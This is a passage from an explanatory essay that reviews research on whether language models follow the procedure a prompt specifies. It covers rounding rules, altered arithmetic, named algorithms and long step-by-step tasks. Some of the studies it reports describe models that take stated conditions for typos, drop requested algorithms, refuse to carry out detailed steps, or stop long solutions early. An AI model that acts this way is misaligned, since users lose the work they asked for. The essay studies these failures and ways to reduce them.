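If a prompt states procedure A and then gives the total 5 for 2.50, 2.50, 1.40, no candidate fits both the statement and the example, but the model still has to produce an answer. Conflicts can also be less obvious. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) describes a rhyming task in which an automatically written instruction led to trivial rhymes, while the examples showed less trivial ones. Performance dropped significantly when the instruction and examples were combined.

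Older studies disagree on what wins such a conflict. *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (2023), a survey, cites a study in which models relied heavily on the examples and even disregarded a detailed definition of the task. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* that replacing the correct labels in examples with random ones barely lowered the scores of 12 models. They concluded that the examples mainly showed the possible answers, the type of input and the format. That may be enough for a task the model already knows, but the choice between A and B depends on the totals being right. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) gave small models examples with the labels reversed, so that positive film reviews counted as negative. Only about 52% of their answers matched the reversed labels, little better than guessing. Si and colleagues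 cite earlier work in which larger models were better at following reversed labels.

The most recent test is *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026), which measures the value of a description as the number of extra examples that would reduce a predictor's error by the same amount. In one calculation, where the task consists of five unknown numbers, a precise description that is certain to be about the right task is worth about 106 examples to an ideal predictor. If there is a 10% chance that the description belongs to another task, it is worth fewer than five examples, however precise it is, because the predictor has no evidence of whether to trust it. Examples can supply that evidence, so after the predictor has seen 100 of them, the same description is worth another 83.

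Nguyen and colleagues tested whether language models reason this way by giving them a few numbers scattered around a hidden mean, with a standard deviation of 60, and asking for the next number. A description might add that the mean came from a normal distribution centred on 510 with a standard deviation of 10. That description is as informative about the mean as 60²/10² = 36 examples. If four numbers average 700, the best answer for someone who trusts the description is (36 × 510 + 4 × 700) / 40 = 529. But if the prompt also gives a 10% chance that the description is wrong, an average so far from 510 means the description is almost certainly wrong, and the best answer is close to 700.

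With reasoning on, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 got as much value from these doubtful descriptions as the ideal predictor did, and Claude Haiku 5.5 got about two thirds as much. With reasoning off, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 did only slightly better than a predictor that never revises its trust in the description. So some current models can notice that examples contradict a description and trust the description less. But these prompts included the probability that the description was wrong and what would be true if it was. An ordinary prompt includes neither, and the tasks involved estimating a number rather than following steps. We therefore can't tell from this study whether a current model would round 2.50 to 3 or to 2 if the rule and the example disagreed.

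Nguyen and colleagues recommend adding examples to an instruction that may be wrong. An expenses rule is correct by definition, so the greater danger is a mistake in an example. The user can reduce that risk by calculating the totals with a short program and by telling the model, "If an example disagrees with the rule, follow the rule and tell me."

### Choosing the examples

Goldman and Kearns show that finding the shortest teaching sequence amounts to a known problem called *minimum set cover*. Each possible example excludes some rivals, and the task is to exclude them all with as few examples as possible. For a prompt, a rough version is good enough:

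1. List the candidates, including unlikely ones, and work out their answers for a range of inputs.
2. Pick the input on which the most rivals differ from the intended procedure. Repeat this with the rivals that remain.
3. Check that every branch of the procedure appears at least once.
4. Look for accidental patterns and break them.
5. State the rule as well.

For procedure A, with a refund of 2.50 counting as −3, this could lead to three examples:

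| Example | Total | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.50, 1.40, 1.40, 1.40 | 6 | B (5), C and D (both 7) |
| 3.50, 1.60, 8.00 | 14 | Sending halves to the odd number (13), dropping the cents unless they are exactly .50 (13) |
| 4.00, refund of 2.50 | 1 | Counting the refund as −2 (2) |

The earlier set of three examples had several accidental patterns. Every list had three prices, and two of the three totals were 7. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) lists models' known tendencies to repeat the most common or most recent answer in the examples, and adds input length as a pattern that researchers have largely overlooked. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends covering different lengths and edge cases while keeping the format of every example exactly the same. For the price lists, this means varying the prices and totals within a fixed layout.

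According to the guide, returns usually start to diminish at four to eight examples. Adding more can do harm. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) found that adding correct examples lowered an instruction-trained model's scores on a general test of conversation. When a user can state the rule in a sentence, as with procedure A, two or three examples that settle doubtful cases are probably more useful than a long list of ordinary ones.

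## When the model uses a different procedure from the one specified

A prompt can settle every choice that matters and still get a different procedure from the one it describes. Suppose an office uses procedure B, which rounds halves to the even number, and the prompt states this rule plainly. For the prices 2.50, 2.50 and 1.40, the total should be 5. A model could depart from the rule in several ways:

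- It rounds halves up from the start, as in procedure A, and answers 7.
- It treats the words "to the even number" as a mistake for "up", and answers 7 to the question it takes the user to have meant.
- It rounds the prices to 2, 2 and 1, finds that 5 is well below the exact sum of 6.40, and starts again with procedure C. It answers 6.

These substitutions need different remedies. Making the rule more prominent may help if the model overlooked it, but will help less if the model treated the rule as a typing error, or followed it and then abandoned it.

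### Why a familiar procedure can win

On the Bayesian account of in-context learning, a procedure's weight depends on its prior as well as on how well it explains the prompt. A strong prior can therefore outweigh a clear instruction if the instruction might be a mistake. Suppose the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of A over B before the model reads the rule, and that a writer who wanted A would write "to the even number" only 1% as often as a writer who wanted B. After the model reads those words, the odds are:

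1,000 × 0.01 = 10 to 1 in favour of A

Suppose the writer adds "This rule is deliberate" to the prompt, and that a writer who wanted A would again be only 1% as likely to add this as one who wanted B. The odds become 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, which is 10 to 1 in favour of B.

These figures are invented, and the objections to the Bayesian account apply here too. Still, the calculation shows how a model could register an instruction correctly but not act on it, a pattern that several experiments have found.

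### Addition in base 9

The early evidence comes from tasks with one familiar rule changed. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave GPT-4 and three other models 11 tasks, each in its usual form and in an altered form that needed the same kind of reasoning. One task was to add two-digit numbers in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries at 9 instead of 10. To add 25 and 37, take 5 + 7, which is one nine and three. Write 3 and carry 1, then add 2 + 3 + 1 to get 6. The answer is 63, while ordinary addition gives 62. (For 21 and 34, both methods give 55, because no column carries.)

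A model might fail because it doesn't know what base 9 is, so the researchers also asked for the number that comes after a given one. In base 9, 18 is followed by 20. Each task had a similar check, and GPT-4 usually passed, but it still scored much lower on the altered tasks. The other models' scores also dropped, and in arithmetic some fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. All the models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11. Base 9 is closer to base 10 than base 16 is, but it is rarer in text, so familiarity seems to have mattered more than closeness.

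A low score doesn't show what the model did instead, since a wrong sum can also come from a mistake in base-9 addition. GPT-4's drawings are easier to interpret. The researchers asked it to write code that drew an object upside down or rotated, along with a line that would normally go at the top of the canvas. In the printed examples, GPT-4 transformed the line correctly, so it had registered the instruction. But it didn't turn the house or the penguin, which looks as if it fell back on its familiar drawing procedure. Its cake and unicorn were barely recognisable, which looks more like poor execution.

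The logic task suggests another kind of replacement. The models had to decide whether a set of premises implied a conclusion. Even with the original premises, which mostly agreed with common sense, the models were more often right when the correct answer matched what they believed about the conclusion. They may have been judging partly whether the conclusion was true, not just whether it followed from the premises.

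Solved examples narrowed the gap in arithmetic. But even with up to 16 sums worked out step by step in the prompt, GPT-4 still did considerably worse in bases 9, 11 and 16 than in base 10, and the gains were levelling off. Wu and colleagues considered it unlikely that any prompt would close the gap completely, though they could not rule it out. They were judging models from early 2023, before developers trained models to reason at length.

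### Taking an unusual condition for a mistake

Training of that kind did not solve the problem and made it worse on some tasks. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested *reasoning models*, which write out long reasoning before they answer, on 164 altered versions of well-known problems. Eighty were puzzles that the alteration made trivial. One says that all twelve coins are identical and asks which is heavier. Another asks how to measure 3 gallons with jugs that include a 3-gallon jug.

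The other 84 were mathematics problems. A language model proposed five altered versions of each of 90 problems from the AIME, an American school competition, and 130 hard problems from the MATH500 test set. A stronger model and a human then checked whether each version was valid, had a solution and led to a different answer from the original. Only 34 of the 450 AIME versions and 50 of the 650 MATH500 versions passed.

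Some of the models can answer with or without a thinking stage, so the researchers could compare the same model in both modes. On the puzzles, the share of correct answers was:

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 37% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 66% |

Jang and colleagues describe three patterns in the reasoning texts, but give no rate for each:

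- *Interpretation overload*: the model keeps reinterpreting a plain question and may drift from one reading to another.
- *Input distrust*: the model assumes a typing or translation error. One puzzle said outright that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (a classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs), and a model took that statement for a typo.
- *Partial instruction attention*: the model acts on only part of the instructions, usually the last or most noticeable part.

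In a puzzle about breeding rabbits, the first pair is "permanently infertile", so the number of rabbits never changes. With thinking, the model dismissed this reading as trivial, decided the pair must be temporarily infertile, and gave the Fibonacci sequence, the well-known answer to the usual puzzle.

The models' responses often reflected the altered condition at first but later ignored it. Another language model judged whether the first 15 paragraphs of each response reflected the conditions in the question. For Qwen3-32B with thinking on, 96% of the puzzle responses did, but only 38% of those ended in a correct answer. Jang and colleagues base their main comparison only on responses that passed this check. This filter probably favours the mode without thinking, because the first 15 paragraphs of a short response may already contain the whole solution. The table above therefore gives the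 unfiltered rates.

The mathematics results are less trustworthy than the puzzle results. Of the six altered mathematics problems that the paper prints, two have wrong answers, and a third asks for the least value of a sum that has no least value. One of the two with wrong answers asks for every x with (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2 and lists 3 and −1, although −1 makes the denominator zero. If the researchers scored with that list, a model that correctly answered 3 would have been marked wrong. If the rest of the set has similar errors, some of the models' apparent stubbornness is careful work.

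The researchers also measured how far each response drifted towards the familiar solution, using the share of its paragraphs that were closer to the original problem's solution than to the altered problem's. Accuracy changed little until this share reached about 40%, then dropped sharply. In the wrong responses, the share rose as the reasoning went on. A model can thus start on the right problem and drift to the familiar one, so a user who reads only the start of the reasoning may miss the change.

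### Abandoning a named algorithm

In the experiments so far, the prompt changed a condition but let the model choose the method. *AlgBench* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has over 3,000 original problems covering 27 algorithms, and each prompt ends with an instruction to use a particular one. The models had to show their thinking and could not run code. DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale, released in December 2025, scored 92% on problems for simple procedures such as recursion, but 49% on a group made up mainly of *dynamic programming* problems. Dynamic programming solves small versions of a problem first, stores the results in a table and builds the full answer from them.

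To study the errors, the researchers took the wrong answers, had one language model divide each response into sections, and had another, OpenAI's o3, label the errors in every section. One class of error, "instruction-inconsistent algorithm", means that the model departed from the requested method, whether or not its own method was sound. It has four subtypes:

| Subtype | What the model does |
|---|---|
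| Brute-force substitution | It tries every possibility instead of using the efficient algorithm. |
| Direct mathematical calculation | It gets the answer from a formula and skips the algorithm. |
| Execution unwillingness | It refuses to carry out the detailed steps. |
| Random guess | It gives a baseless answer or switches to an unrelated method without explanation. |

The paper charts how errors divide between the classes for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, but this class's share would not show how often a model substitutes another procedure. The list of design errors also includes direct mathematical calculation and the choice of an unsuitable algorithm, such as a greedy method for a problem that needs dynamic programming, even though the prompt has already named the right one. If a model drops the right algorithm halfway, the paper counts that as an execution error.

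The researchers also classified only wrong answers, which is a larger gap. One of their problems asks how many ways eight people of different heights can stand in three rows, with six people in front and one in each row behind. Heights must fall from left to right along each row and from back to front in each column. The prompt asks for dynamic programming. But if the rows line up on the left, only one arrangement is possible. The tallest person stands at the back, the next tallest in the middle row, and the rest in descending order along the front, so the answer is 1 and can be found without a table. A model that reached the answer this way would be using a different procedure from the one in the prompt. If its answer matched the key, however, the researchers would count it as correct and not examine its method.

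Sun and colleagues found that when models got dynamic programming problems wrong, they had often designed a correct procedure and then dropped it, which the researchers call a "strategic over-shift". In their example, a model working on a problem about selecting contestants defines a table with four indices, writes the rule for filling it in and sets the first few entries. Then it writes "Wait, maybe there is a better solution" and starts modeling the problem from scratch.

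Sun and colleagues explain this by arguing that current reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding correct answers, favours high-entropy text. A token has low entropy when the model gives one option nearly all the probability, as with a bracket or a number copied from the line above. A table full of such tokens would then push the model towards something else. As evidence, they counted the low-entropy tokens within ten tokens of words that signal a change of plan, such as "wait", "but" and "maybe", and often found numbers and brackets there.

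This is weak evidence for a cause. Working of this kind is mostly figures and brackets, so they would appear near almost any word in it. A fairer test would compare the places where the model switched with places in the same working where it carried on. An even better one would have the model write its table in a less predictable format, to see whether it switched less often. A simpler explanation is that filling in a four-index table by hand takes a very long time, so the model switches to a shorter method. The over-shifts are real enough to look out for, but nobody yet knows why they occur.

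### Instructions about the reasoning itself

If a reasoning model works out its answer before the visible response begins, a user might try to control the reasoning itself. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six openly available models would follow instructions about their reasoning text. Each of the 300 test questions came with one instruction, which required the reasoning to be in a certain language, stay under a word limit, end with a set disclaimer, be formatted as JSON, use only capital letters or contain no commas.

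On average, the models followed the instructions in their reasoning texts 15.6% of the time, and the best model, Qwen3-235B, reached 25.0%. Compliance was 57.3% when the prompt told the models to write their reasoning in the visible response and follow the same rules there. It varied widely by type of instruction. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language, but no model ever followed an instruction to reason in JSON or in capitals. Compliance was also lower on harder sets of questions.

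None of these instructions specified a method, so the results don't show how often a model would fail to follow a request to reason by procedure B. A model could write in capitals and still use any procedure. But the difference between 15.6% and 57.3% suggests that a user should ask for the steps in the response rather than rely on controlling the reasoning before it.

When a reasoning text broke the rule, telling the model so and letting it try again raised average compliance by about 17 points, but no model reached 45%. Further training on compliant reasoning texts raised compliance from 11% to 27% in the openly available GPT-OSS-20B, while its accuracy on the questions fell from 77% to 73%.

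### Getting the model to keep to the procedure

Before changing the prompt, it helps to know whether the model can follow the rule. A user can borrow the comprehension check from Wu and colleagues and ask what 2.50 becomes when halves round to the even number. If the model answers 2 but uses 3 in the total, explaining the rule again probably won't help. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) shows that a model may be able to do something it hardly ever does by default, although the experiment was about solutions, not methods. When a puzzle had several valid solutions, models kept returning the same one. When added facts left only a solution that a model rarely gave, the model usually produced it.

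Naming the algorithm works well when the task is to write code. *The Invisible Lottery* (Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler, 2026) reports over 46,000 experiments in which the prompt did not prescribe an algorithm. Small details of context changed which one the model chose. Even supposedly neutral details, such as a team name or a colour theme, shifted the share of runs that used a given algorithm by an average of 26 percentage points. Naming the algorithm was the most reliable remedy tested. This is consistent with the AlgBench results, because a dynamic programming algorithm takes only a few lines to write as code but can take thousands of steps to carry out by hand.

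Telling the model that the unusual condition is intended helps to some extent. Jang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B hints that the problem contained no typing errors and that it had to follow the instructions as written. They also tried cutting off its thinking after 2,000 tokens. The best of their three hints gave these percentages of correct answers:

| Condition | Altered AIME | Original AIME | Altered MATH500 | Original MATH500 |
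|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 29.6 | 72.8 | 30.6 | 85.5 |
| Best hint | 42.7 | 75.7 | 40.5 | 85.5 |
| Thinking cut off | 51.5 | 28.7 | 42.0 | 68.0 |

The other hints raised scores on the altered problems by 1 to 8 points. All these figures have margins of error of several points, and the faulty answers affect them too. Even so, the best hint didn't lower scores on the original problems, while cutting off the thinking severely lowered AIME scores. Reducing thinking isn't a general remedy. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that on arithmetic with altered rules, models tended to reason straight through without checking. Starting the reasoning with a word such as "Okay" led to more checking and improved performance by up to 60%.

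A bare denial may be too weak, as the Tower of Hanoi example suggests. A prompt will probably work better if it says how the task differs from the familiar one and gives a figure that only the unusual rule produces, such as "2.50 becomes 2". A model can't easily interpret both the rule and the figure as the same typing error.

There is less evidence that forbidding a particular shortcut helps. Wu and colleagues banned ready-made functions such as "rotate" in the drawing task, but they did not measure the effect. The subtypes in AlgBench are still a useful list of shortcuts to consider, though banning one that the model would never take only lengthens the prompt. For procedure B, the likely shortcuts are rounding halves up and adding the exact prices first.

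Requiring the intermediate state has somewhat better support. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested a formula that predicts how accuracy falls as numbers get longer, on the assumption that a model adds the same way at every length. The formula fitted the results for Gemini Flash and a DeepSeek model but not for Gemini Pro, possibly because Gemini Pro chose different algorithms for different lengths. The researchers then wrote a prompt that told the models to split each number into a list of digits, work through the lists and write out the result of every step. They avoided the word "addition" so that the prompt wouldn't trigger methods the models had already learned. With this prompt, the formula fitted the results for all three models. The evidence is indirect, because a good fit doesn't identify the algorithm and the researchers changed several things at once, but we would expect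 this result if the prompt had made Gemini Pro use one method throughout.

A second pass can catch remaining departures from the procedure. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) found that recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, sometimes reason their way to the right rule and then break it in the response. It tested two checks: having the model look for conflicts between instructions, and having it review its own draft. The better of the two reduced such violations of formatting and wording rules by 81–99%. The tests used contradictory instructions, so the benefit may be smaller when a model disregards a procedure.

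For the office that uses procedure B, these remedies could lead to the following prompt:

```
Round each price to the nearest whole euro. If it ends in exactly
.50, round it to the even number: 2.50 becomes 2 and 3.50
becomes 4. This is our office's rule, not a mistake.
```

Do not round halves up, and do not add the exact prices first.
The result may differ from the total on the receipt. That is
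expected, so do not correct it.

In your answer, list each price with its rounded figure. Then add
the rounded figures and give the total.
```

The sentences about the receipt help keep the model from abandoning the procedure. The list makes it easier to see if the model has substituted a different one, though the model could also reach the total some other way and fill in the list afterward.

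## When the model loses its place in a long procedure

The office's prompt for procedure B may work on a receipt with three prices and fail on one with three hundred. Suppose the model applies the right rule to every price it reaches but skips the 143rd, so the total is wrong. The prompt allows only one procedure, and the model made an execution slip while running it. Rewording the rule about halves would not prevent another slip. Since the model may skip a different price next time, the user may see several totals and mistakenly conclude that the prompt is ambiguous.

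A model can also slip by losing the running total, getting a single sum wrong or stopping before the end. A few signs help distinguish slips from an open choice. Slips become more common as the input gets longer, whereas an unsettled rule about halves can affect even a list of three prices. Slips also tend to produce many different totals, while an open choice produces the same few repeatedly. And a model that slipped on a step will often get it right when the user asks for that step alone. None of these signs is conclusive, partly because a long procedure may also lead a model to make a substitution.

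### Arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps

Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, measured how often models complete an arithmetic procedure that the prompt writes out in full. Each procedure starts from two numbers, S1 and S2, and every step computes a new variable from earlier ones. One of their short examples, with S1 = 8 and S2 = 7, goes like this:

1. S3 = S1 + S2 = 15
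2. S4 = S3 − S2 = 8
3. S5 = S4 − S2 = 1
4. S6 = S4 − S2 = 1
5. S7 = S2 + S5 = 8

The answer is 8. Nothing uses S6, so a model could skip step 4 and still be right.

The researchers generated 55,000 such procedures of 5 to 95 steps. Some used a single operation and others mixed all four. They gave the procedures to 15 models with openly available weights, from 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters, and compared each model's first answer with the output of a program, rounded to three decimal places.

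On average, the first answer was right for 63% of the 5-step procedures and 20% of the 95-step ones. Over all lengths, Mistral-7B scored 1.5% and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, scored 60%. Large models also did much worse on long procedures, with gpt-oss-120b and the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.5 each losing more than 55 points between the shortest and longest. Models rarely corrected a wrong first answer, so giving credit for any correct answer in the output raised the average by only about 0.03 points.

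Average accuracy also fell by about 24 points when steps could use variables from up to seven steps earlier, instead of only the latest variable. (The paper's definition of this setting can't be exact, because it requires two different variables from a range that sometimes contains only one. In the printed examples, the second variable is usually the input S2.) Zhou and colleagues had seen a similar drop in their addition traces when the model had to find a digit by its position.

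Models also made arithmetic errors. They scored about 35 points higher on procedures with only addition or subtraction than on those with only multiplication or division. Some products exceeded 10¹⁹⁰, so a model could get a digit wrong even if it never lost its place.

As the procedures grew from 5 steps to 95, accuracy fell by 43 points and the share of outputs with a readable answer fell by about 25. The share with a readable but wrong answer must therefore have risen by about 18 points, so more than half of the additional failures had no readable answer. Models also wrote fewer of the required steps, which Panda and colleagues call *under-execution*. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the share of outputs with the right number of steps fell by 54 points, nearly all because more outputs had too few.

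The paper attributes errors on long procedures mainly to incomplete execution rather than incorrect arithmetic. That claim is probably too strong, given the gap between addition and multiplication. The step counts are also rough, because software counted steps by searching for the word "Step" followed by a number.

A bigger problem is that the prompt contradicts itself. It tells the model to show every intermediate value, but later to output only the tagged answer. Gpt-oss-120b often gave just an answer, which satisfies the second instruction. On the example above, Mistral-7B answered 12, then worked through the steps correctly to 8, and then gave 12 again. The procedure was fully specified, but the conflicting instructions about the answer's format may have caused some of the apparent slips.

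The researchers tested no commercial models. They ran each procedure once with greedy decoding, so the results don't show how much a model's answer would vary between runs. The procedures also had no branches or loops, which real procedures often have.

### Why one slip rate does not fit

The simplest model of slips assumes that every step succeeds with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, and that any slip spoils the answer. The accuracy on *n* steps is then *p*ⁿ. Either of the two averages gives an estimate of *p*, which should predict the other:

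| Estimate based on | *p* | Accuracy at 5 steps | Accuracy at 95 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% at 5 steps | 0.912 | 63% | 0.02% |
| 20% at 95 steps | 0.983 | 92% | 20% |

Both predictions are far off, so no single rate fits. One reason is that the averages combine very different models. Suppose ten of the 15 models got 98.7% of steps right and the other five got 50% right. Average accuracy on the final answer would be about 63% at 5 steps and 19% at 95, close to the real figures, even though each model's rate per step was constant. The weaker models fail almost at once, and the strong ones account for nearly all the correct answers on long procedures.

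Other explanations fit the averages just as well. If every model failed a third of the procedures regardless of length, perhaps because of the answer format, and otherwise got 98.7% of steps right, the averages would again be close to the real ones. Per-step accuracy also varies with the operation. A user therefore can't predict how a model will do on 300 prices from its score on ten. The only safe way to find out is to test it at several lengths, including the longest it will be given.

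A model's slip rate can also change during a run. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The prompt contained a list of words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn the user named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without thinking first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

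The researchers judged each turn by whether the model had correctly updated its own previous total, so an early mistake did not automatically make the later turns wrong. Accuracy still fell from turn to turn. To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with answers that contained a chosen share of errors. At turn 100, accuracy was below its starting level even when all the earlier answers were correct, so the length of the text alone reduced accuracy somewhat. The more errors they inserted, the further accuracy fell. A model that has made mistakes becomes more likely to make others, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*. Larger models were affected too, but models that thought before answering were not.

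If a model's slip rate rose during a run, its accuracy would fall faster than *p*ⁿ. The average accuracies from Panda and colleagues fall more slowly than the rate at 5 steps predicts. The slip rate could still be rising within each model, because averaging strong and weak models together makes the average fall more slowly.

Small improvements in *p* matter a great deal for long procedures. If the rate is constant, the length at which a model has a 50% chance of a perfect run is ln 0.5 / ln *p*, which is 69 steps when *p* is 0.99 and 693 when it is 0.999. Sinha and colleagues also measured this length directly, by asking thinking models to do many steps in a single response. DeepSeek-R1 managed over 100 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 over 2,100. At a constant rate, GPT-5's figure would mean about one slip in 3,000 steps. These results are from September 2025. All three companies have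 since released newer models, which can probably do more steps, but neither study tested them.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known claim that models can't follow a supplied algorithm comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. The player may move only one disc at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs and 1,023 for ten.

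The models did well with a few discs, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero at around eight or nine. The researchers then added an algorithm to the prompt, in pseudocode. To move *n* discs:

1. Move the top *n* − 1 discs to the spare peg, by this same procedure.
2. Move the largest disc to the target peg.
3. Move the *n* − 1 discs on top of it, by this same procedure.

The models failed at about the same point as before. Shojaee and colleagues found this surprising, because carrying out a given method should take less work than discovering one. They concluded that reasoning models have trouble following logical steps as well as finding them.

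Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, raised three objections. The first was that models cut long solutions short. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to avoid a long answer. The second was about another puzzle, River Crossing, which has no solution for six or more pairs of people with a boat that holds three. The researchers had included such cases and scored every response to them as a failure.

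The third was that models evidently knew the solution. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the moves for 15 discs, several models wrote one with "very high accuracy". But he ran only a few trials and gave no exact figures.

The point about River Crossing is sound, and the revised version of the Apple paper drops the cases with six or more pairs. It also reports that models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, though a solution for three pairs takes only 11 moves. The objection about length is weaker. At Lawsen's estimate of about ten tokens per move, a solution for 12 discs fits within the 64,000-token limit, and he acknowledged that most models failed well before that. He suggested that they cut their answers short. That may explain some failures, but not the wrong moves that Shojaee and colleagues recorded. The first wrong move in a solution typically came around move 40 or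 50 of 255 with eight discs, and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten.

The test with the supplied algorithm is also flawed because its prompt said the models "can use this algorithm as a scratchpad", which permits the procedure but doesn't require it. The models had very likely already learned this algorithm in training, so the pseudocode may have added nothing new. The researchers replied to that criticism by repeating the test on a less familiar puzzle, Checker Jumping, and again the algorithm didn't help. But the pseudocode for Checker Jumping tries each possible move and backtracks at dead ends, so a model that followed it faithfully would still have to search for the solution.

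The model also has to keep track of its place in the Hanoi algorithm. Each use of the procedure starts two smaller ones, and the model must remember which of them it has finished. Jojic and colleagues had found that their model counted swaps perfectly only when it wrote down its position at every step, and the Hanoi prompt doesn't include that instruction. Both sides could therefore be right, because the models could state the procedure, as Lawsen found, and still be unable to carry it out by hand for several hundred moves. These models were from early 2025, and the results of Sinha and colleagues suggest that newer ones can carry out more moves.

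### Asking for one step at a time

If a model loses its place, software can keep track of the current step for it. A program shows the model the current state, the model chooses the next step, and the program updates the state and prompts the model again. *Closed-Loop Graph Algorithm Execution with Small Language Models* (Podstawski, 2026) tested this with six standard algorithms on networks of 20 to 30 points, where a run took about 25 steps. The two models, from the Llama and Qwen families, had only 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and Podstawski trained a separate version of each for every algorithm.

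The table gives the results for the trained Qwen model, with a column for what *p*ⁿ would predict:

| Algorithm | Steps correct | Predicted whole runs | Actual whole runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search (visit the points layer by layer) | 97.0% | 46% | 95.3% |
| Colouring (give neighbouring points different colours) | 99.2% | 82% | 86.0% |
| Borůvka (find the cheapest links that join all points) | 92.9% | 17% | 25.3% |
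| Dijkstra (find the shortest routes from one point) | 86.7% | 3% | 17.3% |

Keeping the state outside the model was not enough for the last two, which require repeated comparisons of numbers. A model that gets 93% of steps right still fails most runs of Borůvka's algorithm. A single slip rate is again misleading for breadth-first search, because the Qwen model's mistakes were concentrated in a few networks and most runs contained none.

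Without the extra training, neither model completed a run correctly in 1,800 attempts, even when the prompt asked for a short rationale before each action. Podstawski interprets this as an almost complete inability to execute the algorithms, but ambiguity may explain some of the failures. Breadth-first search can visit a point's neighbours in any order, but only the reference program's order counted as correct. The trained models could learn that order from examples. According to the paper, the prompt for the untrained models specified the format of the action and gave no examples. If it didn't state the order either, a model could run a valid breadth-first search and score zero.

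Software can also make each step more reliable, by asking for it several times. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model with no separate thinking stage. Each call worked as follows:

1. The prompt gives the overall strategy, the current position of the discs and the previous move.
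2. The model returns one move and the new position.
3. Software discards the response if it is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format.
4. Software repeats the call until one combination of move and position is three votes ahead of any other, and passes that position to the next step.

The system completed all the moves without an error. The calculation behind the vote shows why that is possible. If the model is right with probability *p* and there is only one rival answer, the chance that a lead of *k* votes picks the right answer is:

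1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

If the model gets one step in 1,000 wrong, it has practically no chance of completing a million steps without an error unless it uses voting. If an answer must lead by three votes to be accepted, the model accepts a wrong answer about once in a billion steps, and its chance of completing all million steps correctly is about 99.9%.

The formula assumes that slips are independent. In a test that ran 10,000 steps twice, no step went wrong both times, but the full run contained harder steps, including one that took 18 rounds of voting. When a response ran past about 700 tokens, the error rate rose from roughly one in 1,000 to about one in ten. Meyerson and colleagues discarded long or badly formatted responses, which left fewer steps with two wrong votes. The error rate hardly changed with the number of discs, whereas in the Apple experiments models sometimes made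 their first mistake earlier when there were more discs. We would expect this difference if much of the trouble comes from managing a long solution rather than from the individual moves.

This method needs at least three million calls for 20 discs, and someone has to divide the procedure into steps beforehand. It also works only if the right answer to each step is the most likely one. Voting can't settle a choice that the procedure leaves open. If a model rounds 2.50 up in 60% of calls, a vote that requires a large enough lead will return 3 nearly every time, whichever rule the office uses. The answers would then look consistent, and the user wouldn't see the variation that might have revealed the ambiguity.

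### Having a computer run the procedure

For a procedure made of exact operations, it is simpler to have the model write a program and let a computer run it. In Lawsen's test on the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, this took fewer than 5,000 tokens, while listing all 32,767 moves would take over 300,000. Once the program is correct, longer inputs don't cause more errors.

The model may still write the wrong program. *AlgoPilot* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests a system in which one trained model chooses how to solve a problem, with options that include reasoning in words, writing code and using special software for planning or optimisation. A second may write guidance on how to set the problem up. An ordinary model, Qwen3-8B, then produces the solution. Average accuracy over five types of problem rose from 38.4% to 72.9%.

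This gain came from choosing a better method and setting the problem up correctly, not from running code, which the comparison models could also do. To separate these two effects, the researchers used whichever method had worked best for each problem. Accuracy was then 55.5% without the written guidance and 84.5% with it. The difference was greatest for planning problems, where accuracy rose from 11.0% to 91.6%. The hard part of these problems was describing the task to the planning software, and executing a description exactly doesn't help if the description is wrong.

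The wording of the problem also mattered. When Hao and colleagues rephrased each test problem without changing its meaning, the system chose the same method 98% of the time, but its accuracy on logical constraint problems fell from 64.6% to 50.7%. The rephrasing must have affected how the models turned those problems into code.

When the model writes code, the user can see in the program how it resolved an ambiguity in the procedure. If the office uses procedure B, a line with `floor(price + 0.5)` is visibly wrong, and running it on 2.50 confirms this. A saved program also gives the same total for the same receipt every time. If the model writes a new program for each receipt, it can resolve the ambiguity differently each time.

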